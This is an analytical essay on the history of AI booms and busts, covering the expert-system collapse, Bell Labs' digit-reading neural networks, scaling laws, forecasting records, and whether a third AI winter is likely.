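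DARPA gave up on the vehicle at the end of 1987. Reagan-era budget cuts had already helped to shrink the programme, and its leaders moved on to high-performance computing, which meant fast numerical calculation. But Roland and Shiman credit DART, a planning system from the programme, with saving the military more in the first Gulf War than the whole initiative had cost. A DARPA director later said that DART had repaid thirty years of AI investment within months. Both claims deserve some caution, given what DARPA's people told the historians about their own documents.

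Private customers were meanwhile losing interest because expert systems cost too much to maintain. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, but by 1989 it also had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. Other companies had bought software to automate scarce expertise, then found that they had to hire new experts to look after it. Few could afford to, especially as a shortage of AI specialists had pushed up wages. The makers of Lisp machines also faced competition from ordinary workstations, which cost far less and were catching up in speed.

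Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both began as bold ideas whose practicality was disputed, produced impressive prototypes, and reached the market through start-ups with close ties to universities. Database companies such as Oracle thrived. The comparison is evidence against the idea that hype alone killed expert systems, since a product may survive a lot of overselling if customers can run it without a team of specialists.

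This bust meets the test for an AI winter, which the 1970s did not. The Ngram count for "artificial intelligence" fell steeply in the 1990s, and by 2010 the phrase was less than a third as common as at its peak. In *Between the Booms*, Haigh adds that attendance at AI conferences fell sharply after 1986, reached bottom around 1999 and recovered only in the early 2010s. Grants became harder to get, leaving fewer openings for graduate students and young researchers. This strengthens his case against a first winter in the 1970s, because it shows that at least one of his measures does fall during a winter.

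Even so, AI funding and publications rose in South Korea through the late 1980s and early 1990s. American expert systems outlasted the companies that had sold them, and programmers kept automating decisions with explicit rules under the name "business logic". The National Research Council cites a 1997 review that put the North American market for expert systems at roughly $250 million, with more than 12,000 stand-alone systems in use.

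### Who paid for neural networks at Bell Labs?

Law's Bell Labs study follows one line of AI research through this winter. Law attributes the pressure on Bell Labs to the break-up of its parent company, and doesn't discuss DARPA or the expert-system crash.

Under a 1982 agreement with the government, AT&T gave up its regional telephone companies, and its assets fell from about $152 billion in 1983 to $34 billion in 1984. In return it gained the right to sell computers. Robert Lucky, a Bell Labs executive, recalled that the break-up also ended a 1 per cent fee that had supported open-ended research. The department that built the digit readers opened in 1984, just as AT&T wanted technologies it could sell. AT&T paid for the research, and the Postal Service supplied the images. The practical aim was to read handwritten ZIP codes.

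The researchers could report an error rate, which AI's founders had usually lacked. In 1988 their network misread 6 per cent of digits, while the group estimated that people misread 2.5 per cent. Yann LeCun led work on a version that cut the network's rate to 5 per cent. It used backpropagation, which works backwards from a network's errors to adjust the strength of its connections. By 1990 the rate was 3.4 per cent, on images from the post office in Buffalo, New York.

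Law asks what such numbers and the brain metaphors around them left out. Before a digit reached the network, contractors had separated it from its neighbours, and further processing had removed stray marks and scaled the image to a standard size. LeCun and his colleagues called this "minimal preprocessing", though they later admitted that separating the digits was a very difficult problem. In 1993 the researcher Craig Nohl told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that the system recognised about three-quarters of handwritten ZIP codes and sent the rest to human sorters.

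Arithmetic explains some of the gap between 3.4 per cent and a quarter. A ZIP code has five digits, and if the network reads each one correctly 96.6 per cent of the time, with independent errors, it gets all five right only about 84 per cent of the time. Messy envelopes could account for much of the rest. The low error rate was real, but a reader who used it to estimate how much post the machine could sort would have guessed far too high.

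The brain metaphors that Law collects include comparing parts of the network to the visual system of cats and calling a technique that deletes surplus connections "optimal brain damage". But the researchers were not uniformly boastful. John Denker, one of the group's leading researchers, publicly criticised Washington contractors who were promoting neural networks as general problem solvers. The metaphors also probably weren't what kept AT&T funding the work, since the company could see for itself whether the machines read digits.

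Neural networks may also have benefited from not being labelled AI. The leading AI textbooks of the time ignored or dismissed them, and researchers often classed them as pattern recognition or machine learning, so a bad reputation for AI did them less harm. IBM's speech group was in a similar position because, as Haigh notes, IBM did not treat speech recognition as AI, although ARPA had in the 1970s. The group trained statistical models on huge amounts of text, including 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while defending itself against antitrust suits. By 1984 its system could reliably transcribe speech from a vocabulary of 5,000 words, although a mainframe needed all night to process each sentence. Bell Labs' digit reader went on sale in 1996 inside NCR's cheque-processing machines.

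## What can past booms and busts tell us about AI today?

Law comes closest to commenting on the present boom in *There's No Such Thing as 'Generative AI'*, an essay AI Business published on 31 January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He observed that use of the term "generative AI" had risen dramatically since late 2022, and that it covered tools for writing, making images, synthesising speech, coding and composing music. The title rejects the label, but someone who finds a name too vague can still expect the technology to do very well, so the essay is poor evidence of whether Law expected a bust.

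His Bell Labs article is more useful for judging claims that great progress is near. Law noticed that the laboratory's researchers, and the journalists who wrote about them, treated human-like intelligence as a matter of scale. In 1991 *R & D Magazine* said that neural networks "think like you and me". Two years later the *San Francisco Chronicle* forecast that chips would become ten thousand times more intelligent, until they began to approach the complexity of the brain. This view suited Bell Labs, which designed special chips for neural networks, including one that could process a thousand characters a second. Law objected that these claims rested on success at a narrow task. He cited the technology scholar Alison Adam, who had noted that AI researchers often solve a bounded problem and then make a claim about problem solving in general.

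Law also notes that most early applications of the digit readers were inside AT&T, at companies it owned or with the Postal Service. In 1992 a public-relations executive at Bell Labs promised that the research would relieve people of drudgery, but postal workers still had to handle the envelopes the system couldn't read. Law connects those workers with what researchers now call "ghost work", the human labour behind services that look automatic. Readers could apply his approach to any new AI result by asking how narrow the test was and how much human help the system needed.

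In the 1990s, a network that could read digits was not a good reason to expect a general machine. Researchers have since trained much larger networks on far more data, and a single model can now write prose, program and prove theorems. The *Chronicle*'s forecast therefore looks better supported today than it did in 1993. Law was right that the argument for it was weak then, though that doesn't settle whether the forecast will come true.

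Neither of these pieces is a forecast of another AI winter. The case for one comes from other writers.

### The case for a third winter

UnHerd argues bluntly that AI has twice failed to deliver on big promises, that funders withdrew both times, and that the same grandiose claims are visible today. The magazine suspects technology companies of keeping quiet about the earlier winters for fear of bursting the bubble in large language models. But its history is shaky. It dates the second winter to roughly 1998–2005, although DARPA had cancelled new AI spending and the market for Lisp machines had collapsed a decade earlier. On Haigh's figures, attendance at AI conferences was lowest around 1999, about when UnHerd has the winter starting.

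In *Watching the Generative AI Hype Bubble Deflate* (2024), Widder and Hicks made a related case from the history of technology hype cycles. (Law's Bell Labs article cites work by Mar Hicks, a historian of computing, on the erasure of women's labour.) Widder and Hicks pointed out that some companies had added "AI" to their names to raise their share prices. This is a good sign of speculation, since a new name doesn't change what a company sells. It is much weaker evidence about the technology, because companies also added ".com" to their names in the 1990s and the internet turned out to be important.

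Another winter could mean falling AI share prices, less research funding or stalled technical progress, and each needs its own test.

### Share prices

Share prices can fall a long way without any setback in the technology. In 2022 the Nasdaq Composite, an American index dominated by technology companies, fell by about a third, yet OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

The dot-com crash was much deeper. The Nasdaq lost more than a third of its value in the eleven weeks after its peak in March 2000, and more than three-quarters by October 2002.

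Share prices can fall simply because investors become more cautious. Suppose investors expect a company to earn $10 a share each year indefinitely. If they want a return of 5 per cent, they will pay $200 for a share. If they become nervous and want 6.67 per cent, they will pay only $150. The price has fallen by a quarter, even though investors have not changed their minds about what the company will earn or whether its products work.

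### Money for research

If a winter requires annual global investment in AI to fall by at least half, a few bad months on the stock market don't count as one, though they can make it harder for companies to raise money later. The harm depends on how much of their spending their sales cover. A company whose sales pay for half its costs would have to double its revenue or halve its spending if outside investors stopped funding it. Research would be an obvious place to cut, because cutting the computers that serve customers would also reduce revenue.

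Public money doesn't necessarily follow private money. In August 2024, well into the private boom, Britain's new Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that its Conservative predecessor had announced: £800 million for a supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh and £500 million for the AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to powerful computers for AI. Ministers said the previous government had never set aside the money. But in January 2025 the government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* set a goal of expanding the Research Resource at least twentyfold by 2030, and in June 2025 the Treasury promised up to £750 million for a new supercomputer at Edinburgh.

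Edinburgh had also been waiting for a publicly funded computer when Lighthill wrote his report. This time the stated reason for the delay was the budget, and no critic had to persuade anyone that AI was failing. A university group can evidently lose its computer during a boom, and a measure of global investment would not show the loss.

### Technical progress

Forecasts that AI will stall have a poor record so far. On a page dated November 2025, Georgetown Law described an industry looking for a way forward as training data ran short, and said AI was not proving as revolutionary or profitable as many had hoped.

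There was a respectable reason to expect a slowdown. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Its "loss" is low when it gives a high probability to what actually comes next. Researchers have found that loss tends to follow a scaling law, which means that the part of it that training can remove shrinks as a power of the computing used:

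reducible loss ∝ (computing)^−α

With an illustrative α of 0.05, ten times as much computing removes about 11 per cent of the reducible loss. The next tenfold increase removes about 11 per cent of what remains. Each step takes ten times as much computing as the last and reduces the loss by slightly less.

But the formula describes what happens when researchers add computing power and keep their training methods the same. Better methods can lower the loss without more computing power, so diminishing returns to computing power do not show that overall progress must slow. Loss is also only an indirect measure of what a model can do for its users.

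In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, scored 18 months of forecasts about it. The public and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at predicting events, had underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but were also too cautious. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that models would solve 32 per cent of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94 per cent by September. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) by the end of 2026, but Todd counted $100 billion by July.

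Unlike the other forecasters in Todd's results, the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. In the 1960s, Simon and Minsky were too optimistic by decades, and Lighthill, a sceptical outsider, came much closer. But heavily discounting insiders' predictions because of that episode would have led to poor forecasts in 2025 and 2026. Todd's results don't justify the opposite rule either, because 18 months of forecasts that were too low don't show that the next ones will also be too low.

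### How far does the analogy hold?

Very few cases support the argument that a bust will follow today's extravagant promises about AI because such promises came before earlier busts. Haigh's evidence that AI kept growing through the 1970s leaves perhaps one clear winter in the United States. Extravagant promises also don't always end in a winter, as the success of relational databases shows.

On the standard account, two AI winters have begun in the seventy years since the Dartmouth meeting, a rate of about 2.9 per cent a year. As a crude estimate, that rate implies about an 11 per cent chance of another beginning in the four years to the end of 2030. Leaving out the disputed winter of the 1970s roughly halves the estimate, to just under 6 per cent. The estimate therefore depends on a dispute among historians about what happened fifty years ago, and neither figure is based on any information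 about AI today.

The number of booms and busts also depends on the technique. Law notes that popular histories place the "winter" of neural networks in the 1960s and their "summer" in the 1980s, which differs from the usual dates for AI as a whole. He calls accounts that credit the revival mainly to technical advances "folk histories", and points to scholars who stress material, political and social circumstances as well.

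Galanos (2023), in *To Have Done with The Metaphor of Summers and Winters*, proposes abandoning the metaphor altogether. Galanos argues that AI and the internet developed together, and that histories which separate them miss how advances in one were crucial to the other. For example, DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative is usually remembered for its disappointing expert systems. Galanos examines the role of networking in the programme, which grew out of packet switching, the 1970s technique of sending data in small pieces that computers can route separately. The internet later supplied much of the text from which language models learn. Work that a later AI boom depends on can therefore take place while AI itself is out of favour, and a chart of AI funding would not show it.

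AI is also funded differently now. In his column *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (Communications of the ACM), Haigh traces a shift from academic work funded by governments to commercial work funded by investors. In the 1970s one official at ARPA could end a whole line of American research. No single official or report has that power over today's companies, which have paying customers and compete with one another. This is a good reason to doubt that the events of 1973 will repeat themselves, but a weaker reason to doubt a repeat of 1987, because expert systems had paying customers too.

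Private money also brings weaknesses that ARPA's grants did not have, such as debt. When DARPA closed its speech programme in the 1970s, Carnegie Mellon had no lender to repay. A company that borrowed $8 billion to build a $10 billion data centre would lose its entire $2 billion stake if the building and its chips lost a fifth of their value, and it would owe interest whether or not customers arrived.

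The other is concentration. If a few companies place most of the orders for chips and data centres, then when one of them cuts back, its suppliers, their lenders and the builders are hurt too, and may have to cut back as well. Investment could fall by half in this way while the models were still improving. That would be a winter in funding, but not the kind Lighthill predicted, in which the research itself could go no further.

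Research after an AI crash would depend partly on what the crash left behind. Telephone companies laid a lot of optical fibre before the dot-com crash, and it carried internet traffic for years afterwards. AI chips go out of date much sooner than buried cable, but the buildings and power connections would last longer than the chips. Researchers would also keep the methods they had learned and any trained models their owners had released.
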